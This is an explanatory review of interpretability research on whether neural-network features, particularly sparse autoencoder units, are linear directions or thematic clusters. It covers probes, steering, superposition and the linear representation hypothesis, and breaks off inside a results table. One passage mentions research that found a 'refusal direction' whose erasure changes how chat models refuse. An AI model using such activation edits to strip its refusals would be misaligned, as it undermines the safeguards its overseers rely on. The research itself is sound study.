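# Are Learned Features in Neural Networks Directions or Thematic Clusters?

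## What is meant by a feature, a direction and a thematic cluster

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers usually break a network's internal numbers into units called features and give each one a meaning, such as French text, a bug in some code, or the Golden Gate Bridge. On one view, a feature is a direction in the network's internal space, a quantity that a researcher can measure and turn up or down. On the other, many features are thematic clusters, which are looser groupings of content that shares a subject. This second view mainly concerns features found with a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

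### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for that token. Just as two numbers give the position of a point on a sheet of paper, an activation of several thousand numbers gives the position of a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where distances, angles and straight lines are still defined. We can therefore ask where the activations for texts about cats lie, or which way an activation moves when a sentence changes from English to French.

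Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, the layers share one vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector, computes an update and adds it back. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of the word "bank". Its vector starts without context and shifts towards "riverbank" once the layers have added information from the nearby words "water" and "mud".

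A neuron is a single number in an activation, but only where single numbers have a special status, for instance where a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. The residual stream has no neurons in this sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains that one can apply a linear transformation to such a space and undo it in the weights that follow, and the model will behave identically even though its individual coordinates are all different. Even genuine neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues propose that this is due to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and the network can use these to store the extra features. When one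 feature is active, others that overlap with it then look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time.

The field has no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because it would include "cat plus car". The second, any property that humans understand, is too narrow because a network might pick up a chemical regularity that nobody has noticed. They tentatively settled on the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in activations or manipulate through them, and this loose sense is the practical one. The term "SAE feature"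 is more specific and means one unit of a sparse autoencoder. The dispute is over whether a given SAE feature matches a feature in the loose sense.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe. A researcher collects a network's activations for inputs with known labels, such as positive and negative film reviews, and fits a probe to them without changing the network. The probe is a list of weights w and an offset b, chosen so that w·h + b is high for activations h from one class and low for those from the other. If the probe also works on new examples, the property can be read linearly from the activations, but the model may not use it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and a probe gives evidence only about formation.

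A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, from a large store of activations from the model under study. Its encoder computes a strength for each of many units: fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ), where x is the activation, eᵢ a vector of weights and cᵢ an offset. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, and the vectors dᵢ make up the dictionary. Training reduces both the squared error of the rebuilt activation and a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the active units, which pushes most strengths to zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the best-known application, trained SAEs with up to about 34 million units on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance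 in the originals. About 65% of the units in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

Steering means changing an activation while the model runs and looking at what the model then writes. A common method is to take the average activation over inputs with some property, subtract the average over inputs without it (the difference in means), and add a multiple of the result to the residual stream. With an SAE, the researcher can instead clamp one unit, holding its strength at a chosen value whatever the input.

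### Four meanings of "direction"

Each of these tools produces a list of numbers the same length as the activation, and researchers call every such list a direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the word covers several different mathematical objects, and that evidence about one does not automatically apply to another.

The difference in means is the displacement from one average to another, and its length matters as well as its direction.

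A probe's weights are a readout, a rule for turning an activation into a single number. A readout can differ greatly from the displacement that a property produces in the activations. Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that a property, when present, raises both by 1, so the displacement is (1, 1). If the second coordinate also varies widely with the length of the text, a good readout will give that coordinate almost no weight and will be close to (1, 0). Readouts and displacements also respond differently to a change of units. If the first coordinate is measured in units half as large, its entry in the displacement doubles, but its weight in the readout must halve to produce the same number. Yao and colleagues show that there is no general way to convert a readout into a displacement without an assumption about how to measure lengths and angles.

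A dictionary vector dᵢ is one of a set of vectors that are scaled and summed to reconstruct an activation, so what it represents depends on what the other vectors already account for. Each SAE feature has both an encoder vector eᵢ, used to read out how active the feature is, and a decoder vector dᵢ, used in the sum. The two need not point in the same direction.

Finally, a direction can be an axis for editing, meaning that a push along it changes the model's output in a way that matches the feature, without affecting unrelated things. This is a causal claim, so only an intervention can test it.

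Researchers often switch between these meanings. Yao and colleagues give the example of work by Arditi and others on how chat models refuse requests. Arditi's team computed one difference in means and used it in two experiments. In one, they added it at full length. In the other, they scaled it to unit length and erased the part of the activation that lay along it. Both interventions worked, but the vector's length matters only when it is added, so "a single refusal direction" refers to two slightly different things.

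### Three meanings of "cluster"

The simplest kind of cluster is a set of activations that lie close together. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the residual streams of two mid-sized open models into thousands of regions, each with its own centre. Some regions covered a broad theme such as films or emotions. Others gathered around a single word, such as "in", across all sorts of contexts, so activations can lie close together without sharing a theme. Closeness also doesn't count against directions, because the direction view predicts it too. Beckmann and Queloz point out that if "furriness" and "pointy-earedness" are directions, different cats will score high on both and their activations will end up near each other.

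"Cluster" can also mean a set of inputs that activate the same unit and share a subject. This sense matters most for the catalogue view, which *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) states most sharply in describing SAE features as "thematic components rather than steerable directions". The paper compares SAEs to topic models, which are statistical models that describe each document as a mixture of themes from a shared set, and it derives the SAE's training objective from a model of that type. That model still builds each activation by adding vectors, and the paper presents it as an instance of the linear picture. The two camps can therefore agree on how an SAE computes and still disagree about what its units are for.

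The members of a cluster may also be dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that SAE features for mathematics and code sit together in what they call a "lobe". In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped dictionary vectors to find features that need more than one direction, such as the days of the week, which lie around a circle. Such a cluster contains many units, each of which may be broad or narrow. The definitions don't require units that fire on the same texts to have similar vectors, but Li and colleagues found that in language models they do at a coarse scale, far more than chance would give.

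### A unit for bridges

Unit 34M/31164353 of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, which Templeton and colleagues call the Golden Gate Bridge feature, is an example of one object that can fit both descriptions. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. It fires on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers clamped it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. This evidence fits the direction view very well, because the feature is a vector, its strength tracks one thing, and changing that strength changes the model's behavior accordingly.

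The unit also activates, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. To check the label, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about a thousand of the unit's activations from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored well. But weak activations are far more common, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 critique, estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the unit's activations. The median activation is on text irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own scoring. A description based on the unit's full range of activations would more likely be "landmarks and similar places, especially the Golden Gate Bridge".

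*Scaling Monosemanticity* replies that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. It suggests that weak activations may be less specific because they reflect low confidence that the bridge is present, a relationship between ideas, interference, or faults in the SAE. A relationship between ideas would favour the catalogue view and low confidence the direction view, but the scores don't distinguish between these explanations. The clamping experiment doesn't settle the question either. Ten times the feature's maximum activation is far outside anything the model meets in ordinary use, and the paper describes the result as "thematically-related model behavior", which pushing the model strongly toward a subject would produce just as well as precise control.

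One unit fires on transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. But Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that it did not fire on most of the snippets plainly about transit infrastructure that a model had picked out, including one about tunnel-boring machines. The report also describes similar gaps for units labelled "brain sciences" and "tourist attractions", and some evidence that several units jointly represent a broad topic. A unit can therefore respond to some things outside its label and still miss much of what the label covers.

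### How the two views arose

The idea that meaning lies along directions goes back to work on word vectors by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. They found that the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so arithmetic on the vectors could complete analogies. However, Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on analogy tests but fell below 30% on a larger and more varied benchmark.

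In 2022 Elhage and colleagues turned the intuition into a general claim about neural networks, that features correspond to directions and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. They expected this because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can detect a linear feature in one step, while a nonlinear one would take several. This claim is known as the "linear representation hypothesis". Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers with the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

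In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith distinguished a weak version of the claim, that networks represent *some* features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent *all* features that way. Smith thought there was good evidence for the weak version and that the strong version was probably false. Finding many linear features is little evidence about whatever is not linear. A network may also act on something without storing it anywhere as a separate item. For example, a chess program may choose one move over another because of a long search through possible continuations, without the reason for that choice being represented anywhere inside it. Smith added that people often assume each direction will have a meaning humans can understand by itself. But a counter that tracks steps in an internal procedure could be linear and still correspond to nothing in the input. If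 these doubts are right, even a complete list of features would not fully explain the model.

Circular features count against the strong version if a direction has to be a single line. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, responded in the Anthropic updates that the original definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale linearly, and that the second is the one that matters. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute the weak version, because a defender can always answer that the feature in question was not one of the "some". They propose testing the claim one feature, layer and dataset at a time.

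The thematic challenge came after several years of mixed results with SAEs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) lists complaints from earlier studies: SAE features often fail to have the causal effects that their labels suggest, they add little to probing, and one concept may split across several units. Girrbach and Akata take such failures as a sign that people have been expecting the wrong thing from SAEs. Shafran and colleagues challenge a different assumption, that the useful units are directions with the same meaning everywhere in the space. They replace these directions with regions that each have their own local directions.

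### What depends on the answer

An engineer might want to shut a system down whenever a "code error" unit fires. This alarm is sensible if the unit is a variable that tracks errors. But if the unit is a theme centered on errors, the alarm will also go off on a lot of code without errors, and raising the threshold will make it miss real ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises this concern. A theme is the right kind of unit for finding out what a large collection of text or images contains, and Girrbach and Akata recommend SAEs for that work.

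Whether features are directions matters even more for editing a model than for reading it. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) uses the linear representation hypothesis to explain why changing a model through its activations can work at all. If the hypothesis fails for one feature, a steering vector that has worked in tests for another still works. But engineers then have no general reason to expect the same success with a new feature or layer, and have to test again.

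## What the mathematics says about directions and clusters

Directions and clusters sound like rival accounts of where activations lie, but the same set of activations can fit both exactly.

### Two clusters that are also a direction

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates and half the texts in a collection are about cooking. Activations for the other texts form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud centred on (0, 0), and those for the cooking texts form a cloud of the same shape centred on (2, 0). Within each cloud, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so each cloud is a long, thin ellipse that slopes upward at 45 degrees.

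That describes the activations in terms of clusters. In terms of directions, each activation is x = z·(2, 0) + noise, where z is 1 for a cooking text and 0 for any other, and the noise has the same elliptical shape. Each activation has the same probability under both descriptions, so no amount of data on where the activations lie can favour one over the other.

The difference in means is (2, 0). For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, the best linear readout is the inverse of their covariance matrix multiplied by the difference in means. Here it points along (1, −0.9), 42 degrees away from the difference in means. It classifies 98.9% of the activations correctly, compared with 84.1% for a readout along the difference in means. The second coordinate carries no information about cooking by itself, but it can be used to predict most of the noise in the first. If the second coordinate is high,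 the first is probably high too, for reasons unrelated to cooking, and the readout corrects for this by subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate.

For editing, though, (2, 0) is the better direction. Adding it to the activations of the other texts moves their cloud exactly onto the cooking cloud. If an engineer instead pushes the activations along the readout, (1, −0.9), until their average score matches that of the cooking texts, the cloud ends up centred on about (1.10, −0.99). Its second coordinate has fallen by about 1, although cooking has no effect on that coordinate. Any later part of the network that depends on the second coordinate will behave differently.

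So a successful linear probe doesn't show whether a property is a direction or a cluster, and the best vector for reading a property isn't necessarily the best one for editing it. The direction view needs a stronger claim than separability, such as that points between the two centres represent intermediate amounts of the property, or that the same step of (2, 0) adds the property to quite different kinds of activations.

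### Why a readout is not a displacement

The gap between the two vectors in this example depends on the coordinates. If we multiply every activation x by an invertible matrix A and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, the model's outputs stay the same. A displacement v, the difference between two activations, becomes Av. A readout w has to give the same number as before, so it becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, because (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ax) = w·x. Yao and colleagues treat readouts and displacements as different kinds of object for this reason.

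In the cooking example, we can choose an A that squeezes both ellipses into circles, which is called whitening. The best readout and the difference in means, which were 42 degrees apart, then point the same way. The best readout still classifies 98.9% correctly, because every linear readout has an exact counterpart in the new coordinates. A readout along the difference in means now also classifies 98.9% correctly.

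Converting a readout into a displacement requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Yao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed inner product, the conversion gives consistent answers only under changes of coordinates that preserve lengths and angles, such as rotations. If only the direction of the result matters, uniform rescaling is harmless too. Computing a difference in means doesn't require an inner product, but training a probe with the usual penalty on large weights does, and so does computing the cosine similarity between a probe and a steering vector. Researchers often compute such cosines, or add a probe's weights directly to activations, without stating that they are assuming Euclidean geometry.

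In some parts of a transformer, no fixed inner product gives a meaningful measure of similarity. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, compares a query vector with a key vector by taking their dot product. In the basic version of attention, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these dot products, and so the model's outputs, unchanged. But it can change the angles between keys, so a finding that two keys are "similar" depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the model happens to have.

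Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights and that the angles in that set are real. But they argue that anyone who attributes those angles to more than one training run must show that they recur in other runs, and that researchers rarely do so.

### Three linear claims and the last layer

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) is the best-known attempt to connect reading with editing. It starts from the last step of a language model, where the model takes the dot product of its final activation λ with an output vector γ(y) for each token y in the vocabulary. The softmax rule then gives each token a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). In the paper, a concept is something that can change independently of other things, like male to female, and is defined through pairs of words such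 as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman".

They then separate three claims that people make when they call such a concept linear. The subspace claim is that differences such as γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) all point in the same direction. The measurement claim is that a linear probe on λ gives the probability of the concept. The intervention claim is that adding some vector to λ changes the concept without changing others.

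Measurement follows directly from the subspace claim. Under softmax, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), and the log-odds between any two tokens are likewise linear in λ. If all the pairs share a direction, one readout therefore gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a scale factor for each. The only part of this that could be false is that different pairs share a direction. A probe trained to detect French might learn to use gender as a cue if the French texts in its dataset were mostly about men, but a readout built from the differences between paired words would not.

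Intervening on gender requires a vector whose dot product is positive with the readout for gender and zero with the readout for every concept that can vary independently of gender. Language is one such concept, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of gender and language. Park and colleagues find this vector by choosing an inner product under which independent concepts are perpendicular, which they call a causal inner product. They prove that, if there are enough independent concepts, this inner product converts each concept's readout into the vector that edits that concept, which unites the three claims.

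To estimate it, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its values on two independent concepts are uncorrelated. The editing vector is then Cov(γ)⁻¹ times the readout, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. In a space of d dimensions, the assumption leaves d numbers in the inner product free, and they set these to the simplest values because they had no principle for choosing.

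"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether concepts correspond to directions in LLaMA-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It used 27 concepts, such as verb tenses and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than those between 100,000 random pairs did. Adding larger multiples of the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of the prompt "Long live the" moved "queen" to the top of the predictions and pushed "king" out of the top five.

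This is weaker evidence about the model than it looks. Adding a vector u to λ changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by u·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), whatever the prompt. This change depends only on the output vectors, so one could calculate it without giving the model any text.

The theorem covers only the last layer because that is the only layer where a dot product followed by softmax turns the activation into a prediction. Activations from earlier layers still have to pass through attention and nonlinear neurons, and Park and colleagues state that they do not address those layers. But most interpretability work studies these earlier layers, and Lee and colleagues point out that probing and steering studies usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which nobody has explained.

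Lee and colleagues suggest that the claims can be united at any layer. If x·v measures a feature, then adding αv to x raises the measurement by α‖v‖². This is true, but it assumes that the same vector works for both reading and editing. In the cooking example, the correct vector for editing is the difference in means, which is a poor readout.

Defining concepts by word pairs is a further limit. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that no pair of single tokens defines truthfulness, and that one pair can represent several concepts at once. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender and are also different playing cards.

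### When the conversion changes from place to place

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes all three people behind the 2023 paper, abandons the single inner product for the whole space. It calls adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch". It replaces ordinary distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's predictions change. Each activation λ then has a second set of coordinates, φ(λ), the average of the output vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities for them. A probe's weights belong in this second space, so the team adds them there and then finds the λ that corresponds to the result.

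For a small step of size ε along a readout β, the change in the activation, Δλ, must satisfy Cov(γ | λ)Δλ = εβ. The 2023 method used one covariance matrix for the whole vocabulary, but the matrix here weights each token by its current probability. It therefore varies with λ, and so does the Δλ needed for a given readout. This partly supports the view that useful directions are local, although the derivation holds only where softmax acts directly on the activation.

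Park and colleagues prove that their method reaches a chosen probe score with the least possible change in the predictions. If the probe captures the concept perfectly and the predictions split neatly into the concept and everything else, the method also disturbs everything else as little as possible. On the language model Gemma-3-4B and an image–text model, it preserved unrelated predictions better than adding the vector did. In one test, the aim was to switch the verb following "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" to the third person. Plain addition moved some probability to unrelated words such as "to", while the new method moved it from "maintain" to "maintains". Plain addition did better when the vector was a difference in means, as one would expect if a displacement is the right thing to add.

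The same geometry affects cluster centres. The point halfway between two final activations favours whatever both make likely, rather than giving the average of their predictions. The image–text model gave a picture of a black-and-white dog a much higher probability halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either end. A cluster's centre is also an average of activations, so at this layer it may not behave like a typical member of the cluster.

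### Nearly perpendicular by default

Park and colleagues also reported that most of their 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this is weak evidence that the model keeps independent concepts apart, because almost any set of vectors would give the same result. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. In Gemma-2B, the model used in a follow-up paper by Park's group, n is 2,048, so the standard deviation is about 0.02. The causal inner product brings vectors even closer to perpendicular, because it amounts to whitening the output vectors, which spreads them as far apart as possible.

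The critics reran the follow-up paper's code on cases where it should have failed. Words for joy came out roughly perpendicular to words for sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", had much the same geometry as real categories of animals. So did random, untrained output vectors.

Kiho Park replied in the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024). The critics had not estimated a direction for joy, and when Park did, its cosine with sadness was about 0.22. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and added some. The follow-up paper had claimed that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". When Park shuffled the output vectors among the words, the two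 were still perpendicular, simply because every mammal was also on the list of animals. When Park estimated the vectors from separate sets of words, the result held only for the real vocabulary.

The last test does show a modest result, that vectors for mammals and for animals share a component even if no word contributes to both. This is not true of arbitrary lists. The objection does not affect the theorem, and the finding that word pairs line up was compared with a random baseline from the start. But a small cosine between two vectors is not evidence that the model treats them as separate variables.

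### How many features fit

Superposition is possible because nearly perpendicular vectors are so plentiful, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) work out its limits in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active in any one text. The activation has d dimensions and is a sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i, between −1 and 1, and aᵢ is its representation vector. They call this linear representation. Linear accessibility also requires each feature to have a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation recovers zᵢ to within a small error ε.

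Classical results from the field of compressed sensing show that d = O(k log(m/k)) dimensions are enough if the decoder may be nonlinear. The number of dimensions then needs to grow only in proportion to the number of active features times a logarithm. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs d = Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)) dimensions and that d = O(k² log m) are enough, so the requirement is nearly quadratic in the number of active features. (O marks an upper limit on growth and Ω a lower one, both ignoring constant factors, which here depend on ε.)

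The square in k² log m comes from interference. A probe for feature i picks up a contribution bᵢ·aⱼ from every other active feature j, and in the worst case these all have the same sign. To keep their total below ε, each has to be below about ε/k. Random vectors achieve an overlap that small only if d is proportional to (log m)/(ε/k)², which scales as k² log m for fixed ε. The lower bound holds because, with fewer dimensions, some probe must overlap too strongly with many other features at once.

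By the formula in their proof, the number of dimensions needed grows much faster with the number of features active at once than with the total number of features. Suppose there are a million features, ten are active at once, and the error must stay below one half, which is enough to tell 0 from 1. Random vectors in about 26,000 dimensions then work with 99% probability. Ten times as many features would need only about 29,000 dimensions, but doubling the number of active features would need about 103,000.

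The largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE has 34 million units, with just under 300 active on an average token. At that scale, the same construction would need tens of millions of dimensions, far more than any real residual stream has. The features may still fit, because the guarantee covers the worst combination of active features, which ordinary text may never contain. But the result makes interference a serious candidate for explaining weak activations on unrelated text. Adding an offset and an activation function to each probe, as an SAE's encoder does, does not help much, since the same lower bound applies.

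Linear accessibility also places few limits on how features are arranged. Let "cat" have the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" the vector (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away. The probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" then recover both strengths perfectly. This works because each probe is perpendicular to the *other* feature's representation vector. Garg and colleagues show that in high dimensions all the representation vectors can point in nearly the same direction, and so can all the probes, while each feature's probe is almost perpendicular to its own representation vector. This arrangement requires long vectors, so it is impossible if all of them have a length close to 1.

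A tight bundle of representation vectors can therefore represent many separate features, each readable by itself. A group of similar dictionary vectors in an SAE does not show that its units are merely parts of one theme. A unit's encoder and decoder vectors can also differ without either being wrong, since reading a feature and representing it can require different vectors.

The result assumes that networks store features linearly and concerns how many would fit, so it does not show that networks do store them this way. It removes one objection to the direction view, that there is not enough room. It does not settle when a later layer can linearly read features that an earlier layer has not stored as a sum.

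### A version of the hypothesis that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that separates these questions. A claim must specify a model M, a location l within it, a feature f, a distribution of inputs D, a way of scoring errors and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented at l if some matrix W and offset b can predict it from the activations x there, as W·x + b, with an average error of at most ε over inputs from D. This part of the definition concerns formation, meaning whether the network has arranged its activations so that the feature is linearly readable.

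The other part is whether the model uses the representation. It does if an intervention that the researcher specifies on the activation changes the model's output in the way that changing the feature should. The intervention could be adding a vector or swapping in part of the activation from another text.

Changing any item in the definition can change the answer. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes did badly at telling black pieces from white ones but were 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The claim "the model represents the board linearly" was therefore false for the first choice of f and true for the second. Evidence about one model also doesn't establish the claim for its successor, so each new generation has to be tested again.

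The definition makes the hypothesis falsifiable, but its formation part is easy to satisfy, which favors the direction view. The two cooking clusters satisfy it. So do the days of the week, even if they lie around a circle. Scoring each day by the dot product of a representation with that day's position, then choosing the highest score, classifies every day correctly, even though no single direction runs from Monday to Sunday.

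Testing how the network uses a feature can distinguish the two views only if they differ in what they predict about the intervention. Moving an activation from the centre of one cluster to the centre of another should work under either view. Adding half the displacement between the centres, or adding all of it to an activation from an unrelated cluster, is a harder test because only the direction view predicts the result.

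## The argument that sparse autoencoder features are topics

Girrbach and Akata argue that SAE features are themes, in which case editing one at a time should give poor control over a model. Their paper came out in November 2025 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It derives the SAE loss from a topic model and uses SAEs to find topics in collections of texts and images. The topics are good, and the derivation is mostly sound. But neither the mathematics nor the experiments establish the claim that SAE features are not steerable directions.

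### From words to embeddings

*Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the best-known topic model, LDA. A topic in LDA is a list of probabilities, one for each word in a vocabulary. A genetics topic, for example, gives high probability to "gene" and "DNA". To generate a document, the model first draws a topic mixture, such as 60% genetics and 40% computing, from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard distribution over lists of proportions that add up to 1. Then, for each word in the document, it picks a topic at random according to the mixture and picks a word at random from that topic. People don't write this way, but an algorithm can use the model to look for the topics and mixtures that make a real collection of documents likely.

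Blei's *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models* describes an algorithm that fit 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science* without using any labels. One article, about how many genes an organism needs to survive, used only a handful of the topics. The most frequent words in one of these topics were "human", "genome" and "dna", and in another "computer", "models" and "information".

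Blei and colleagues distinguish LDA from simple clustering, which assigns each document to just one group. Girrbach and Akata call SAE features "thematic clusters", but their model, like LDA, mixes topics.

They replace the document's words with its embedding, a single list of numbers that a neural network computes for a whole document or image. Their continuous topic model generates an embedding D in five steps:

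1. Draw a topic mixture θ from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
2. Draw the number of contributions, which plays the part of the number of words.
3. For each contribution, pick a topic k according to θ, and draw a vector from a Gaussian cloud around that topic's central direction μₖ.
4. Draw a positive strength from a gamma distribution and multiply the vector by it.
5. Add up all the contributions and some Gaussian noise.

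The strengths have no counterpart in LDA. Girrbach and Akata need them because a weighted average of a fixed set of points always lies between those points, while embeddings can lie further out. They also say the strengths reflect a choice to treat topics as directions instead of centroids.

### Deriving the loss

Getting from this model to an SAE takes three assumptions.

An embedding can be modeled as the sum of a huge number of tiny contributions, each from one topic. As the number grows and each contribution shrinks, those from topic k add up to a total strength aₖ, which follows a gamma distribution. A constant κ controls how closely the topics' shares of the embedding match the mixture θ. If κ is large, they match almost exactly, so aₖ is approximately s·θₖ, where s is the embedding's total strength.

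Another assumption is that the cloud around each topic's direction shrinks to nothing, so that every contribution from topic k points exactly along μₖ. The embedding is then D = a₁μ₁ + a₂μ₂ + … + noise. This is the decoder of an SAE, with the vectors μₖ as its dictionary.

Finally, the topics have to be independent, with no mixture more likely than any other. Girrbach and Akata also set κ to 1, which gives the total strength s an exponential distribution with density proportional to e^(−βs), so large totals are rare.

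Now suppose that we have an embedding D and want the most probable strengths. If the noise has variance σ², the probability of D given the strengths is proportional to exp(−‖D − Σaₖμₖ‖²/2σ²). By Bayes' rule, we multiply this by the prior, e^(−βs), and look for the maximum. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign turns the problem into minimising

‖D − Σaₖμₖ‖²/(2σ²) + β(a₁ + a₂ + …).

This is the usual SAE loss with an L1 sparsity penalty. An SAE's encoder computes approximate strengths in one step instead of searching for the minimum separately for each embedding.

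Many recent SAEs replace the L1 penalty with a fixed number of active units. An appendix derives these SAEs from the same topic model, with one more approximation. The encoder picks a set of active topics directly, because finding the best set would mean comparing every possible combination.

### One solution, two readings

Take a dictionary of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, A and B, and an embedding of (3, 2), meaning 3 along A and 2 along B. With a noise variance of 1 and β = 1, the loss is

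½(3 − a)² + ½(2 − b)² + a + b.

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives a = 2 and b = 1, where the loss is 4. Rebuilding the embedding perfectly, with a = 3 and b = 2, gives a loss of 5, because the penalty rises by more than the error falls. Here, an encoder can compute the exact solution by subtracting 1 from each coordinate and replacing any negative result with 0. When dictionary vectors overlap, it can usually only approximate the solution.

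In a topic model, the solution (2, 1) means two thirds topic A and one third topic B, with a total strength of 3. The same information can be expressed as a set of directions, with feature A at 2 and feature B at 1.

The topic reading and the variable reading differ only over what the feature strengths do in the network. An embedding of (5, 3) has the solution (4, 2), which is the same mixture as (2, 1) at twice the strength. On the topic reading, the two texts are about the same subjects in the same proportions. If A and B are variables that the network computes with, both have doubled, and later layers may respond quite differently. The loss is the same on both readings, so a researcher has to change the strengths in a running network to tell them apart.

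### How good the topics are

An SAE doesn't come with word lists, and it has too many units to read. Girrbach and Akata solve both problems with SAE-TM. They fit a list of word probabilities to each unit, so that the active units together predict which words a document contains. A shared background list accounts for words that are common across documents. They then represent each unit by the average vector of the words on its list, group units with similar averages, and merge each group into one topic. Users can choose the number of topics without retraining the SAE.

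The text experiments used newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets. The image experiments used the standard datasets CIFAR-100, Food-101 and SUN397, and took their words from captions written by another model. Both sets of experiments compared SAE-TM with eight neural topic models. The language model Phi-4 rated how well each topic's top 20 words belonged together, on a scale from 0 to 100. It also tried to identify a word from another topic mixed in with five of those 20 words, where a random guess would be right one time in six. The diversity score measures how far apart the topics' words are in meaning.

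| Measure | SAE-TM, 50 topics | Best baseline, 50 topics | SAE-TM, 500 topics | Best baseline, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: coherence rating | 77.25 | 70.24 (CombinedTM) | 71.22 | 59.61 (AVITM) |
| Text: intruders found (%) | 54.31 | 44.61 (TSCTM) | 40.49 | 31.79 (CombinedTM) |
| Text: diversity | 3.67 | 3.87 (TSCTM) | 3.57 | 3.70 (TSCTM) |
| Images: coherence rating | 85.05 | 80.40 (TSCTM) | 84.43 | 74.06 (AVITM) |
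| Images: intruders found (%) | 42.57 | 42.30 (CombinedTM) | 36.54 | 31.05 (FASTopic) |
| Images: diversity | 3.70 | 3.94 (DecTM) | 3.53 | 3.83 (TSCTM) |

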